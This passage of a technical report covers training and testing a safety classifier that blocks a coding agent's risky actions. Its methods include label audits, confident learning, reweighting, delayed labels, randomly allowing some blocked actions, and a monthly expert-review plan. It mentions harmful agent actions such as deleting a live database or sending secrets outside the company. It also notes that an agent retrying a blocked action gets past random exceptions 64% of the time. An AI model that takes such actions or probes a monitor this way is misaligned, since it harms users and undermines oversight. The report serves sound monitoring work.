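Correcting the labels lowered the measured performance of all five vulnerability detectors that Zhang and Chen tested on Big-Vul and DiverseVul. LineVul's F1 score on Big-Vul fell from 0.86 to 0.59, although the scores it gave the functions had not changed. Retraining on the corrected labels raised its F1 score to 0.66. On each dataset, four of the five detectors improved with retraining, but much of the gain on Big-Vul came from functions whose labels the agent had rejected. With those functions removed from the test, four of the five did worse after retraining. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

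The audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per label and cost $60,000, or roughly $1.70 per label. That is cheap compared with expert work, but the audit covered only the "vulnerable" labels. Nobody tested the hundreds of thousands of functions in the datasets labelled "non-vulnerable". Leaving out the undecided cases may also bias the data toward flaws that are easy to trigger.

A team could replay an AI agent's commands, for example by running a deletion on a copy of the files and checking what disappears. The replay would show the damage but not whether the user had agreed to it, and questions of consent caused most of the misses Anthropic examined.

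### Clean or reweight the labels statistically

Confident learning finds labels that are probably wrong without anyone inspecting the cases. A team splits its data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels of the part left out, repeating this until every case has a prediction. The average predicted probability of each label becomes the threshold for that label. If a case labelled "safe" has a predicted probability of harm above the threshold for "harmful", and "harmful" is the most likely of the labels that pass their thresholds, the method flags the "safe" label as a probable error. The team then removes the most doubtful cases.

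*Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used confident learning to clean the training labels for a model that traces bugs. The model ranks the lines deleted by a bug fix by how likely each is to have caused the bug. Without cleaning, it put the right commit first in 80.7% of cases. Confident learning raised this to 82.7%, or about 16 more commits out of 819. Six other cleaning methods gave between 78.4% and 79.8%, which is worse than no cleaning.

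This is weak evidence for cleaning correction labels. People had already checked the dataset by hand, so it contained fewer errors than raw SZZ labels. It included only bugs caused by deleted lines, which excludes the omissions that SZZ misses most often. The researchers also shuffled the data before splitting it, so the test set was not limited to bugs that came after those in the training set.

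Confident learning works best on random errors and can make systematic ones worse. In the earlier example of visible and quiet actions, people corrected only 25 of the 1,000 quiet actions, although half were harmful. A model trained on those labels gives every quiet action a 97.5% probability of being safe. This is higher than the average of about 93% for actions labelled "safe", so the method would count all 25 correct "harmful" labels as errors. Removing them would leave the classifier with no quiet actions labelled "harmful" to learn from.

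The weighting method for positive-unlabelled data needs the probability that people correct each kind of harm, which a team can estimate from an audit or a set of planted faults. If an audit of 200 uncorrected quiet actions finds 97 harmful ones, the team can estimate that people correct about 5% of quiet harm and weight the corrected actions accordingly. The weights remove the bias but add noise, since 25 examples must represent 500. Also training on the 97 newly found cases may be better.

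### Wait for labels, then test on later outputs

A team that waits for late corrections should hold back corrected and uncorrected outputs for the same time, and set that time separately for each kind of harm. Three months is long enough for harms whose corrections take a month on average to arrive. If the average is two years, it takes about four and a half years for even 90% of the corrections to arrive. For harms that surface this slowly, an audit is the only practical choice.

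A realistic test also requires a cut-off date. Suppose a team trains a classifier on outputs and corrections recorded by 30 June. It tests the classifier on outputs from July to September, but waits until the end of December to label them so that corrections have time to arrive. If the training data included a correction from August, the classifier would be using information that nobody had in June.

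The drawback is that the results arrive six months after training, when the company may already have replaced the agent's model. Auditing can shorten the delay, because an expert can often recognise a harmful action before anyone complains. Neither waiting nor testing on later data helps with harm that nobody ever corrects.

### Learn from outputs that the classifier stopped

A company can learn what some blocked actions would have done by letting a small random share of them go ahead. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 low-stakes actions a month, and the company lets a random 5% through. If experts find that five of those 50 did harm, the estimated harm rate among all blocked actions is 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 21%. After a year of results at the same rate, the interval narrows to about 8% to 13%.

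The company would also have allowed 60 harmful actions that it could have stopped. That is acceptable only if the damage is small and reversible, and affects people who have agreed to the risk. Overwriting a scratch file might qualify on Anthropic's severity scale, but deleting a live database or sending customers' data to an outside service would not, however much the company might learn. Auto mode already has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside the company, and the company should never make random exceptions for these actions.

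Random exceptions also create a security problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, an agent that tries a blocked action 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The company should therefore make one random choice per task and apply it to every attempt.

For serious actions, experts can judge a sample of the blocked cases from the session record, or run them in an isolated copy of the environment. Expert judgement is less informative than a real outcome, but it avoids the risk of harm. Where a classifier only flags actions, the team can hide the flag in a random share of low-risk cases. The corrections in those cases show what people do when they don't see a flag.

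### A labelling plan for one agent

Suppose a company wants to train a classifier for its coding agent. Each month, the agent takes 10,000 actions, as in the running example, and the current classifier blocks another 300. The company records the agent's model, the rules in force, the classifier's score and the date of any correction. After three months, an AI agent traces each correction to the action that caused the problem. Experts then judge four groups of cases against the written rules, spending three minutes on each case.

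| Cases to judge each month | Number | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corrected actions | 100 | 5 | Remove false "harmful" labels |
| Uncorrected actions, sampled by score | 1,000 | 50 | Find harm that nobody corrected |
| Planted harmful actions | 100 | 5 | Measure how much the experts miss |
| Blocked actions, sampled at random | 100 | 5 | Find out whether the blocks were justified |

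The experts see all the cases in one mixed queue. For corrected actions, they read the user's complaint only after giving a first verdict, which they may then change. The company decides against letting some low-stakes blocked actions through at random. If 120 of the 300 blocked actions were low-stakes, letting 5% of those through would give only six cases a month.

Suppose the experts catch 80 of the 100 planted actions. If they catch the same share of real ones, they will find about 40 harmful actions in the uncorrected sample instead of 50. The weighted estimate is then about 120 hidden harmful actions, and dividing by 0.8 brings it back to 150. The accuracy of this adjustment depends on how realistic the planted actions are.

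The original correction labels marked 100 actions "harmful", and half of those labels were wrong. Among the actions that ran, the company now has about 90 confirmed harmful ones, including 40 that nobody had corrected. It trains the classifier on these and on the actions the experts judged harmless, weighted to reflect how it sampled them. It also adds the blocked actions that the experts judged, with separate weights, and leaves out the planted actions.

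It tests the classifier only on later months. Suppose that in one such month, the experts find 50 harmful actions among the corrected ones, 38 in the high-scoring part of the audit and two in the rest. The new classifier flags 45, 36 and none of them. Measured on the corrected actions alone, its recall is 90%. With the weights, it is much lower:

(45 + 36 × 2.5 + 0 × 14.8) / (50 + 38 × 2.5 + 2 × 14.8) ≈ 77%

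The two low-scoring actions account for about a sixth of the estimated harm, so the company should combine several months of data before relying on the estimate. Six months would provide about 540 harmful cases, ten times as many as Anthropic had.

When the company replaces the agent's model, it starts auditing the new model's actions immediately instead of waiting three months. It repeats the audit once users have had time to complain, because some harm becomes clear only later. When the company changes a rule, the experts relabel the old cases the change affects.

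A team with only ten hours a month could judge the 100 corrected actions and a random 100 of the uncorrected ones each month. After a year, it would have read 1,200 uncorrected actions and found about 18 harmful ones. That sample would be enough to estimate how much harm people miss, but 18 examples are too few to train a classifier to recognise it.
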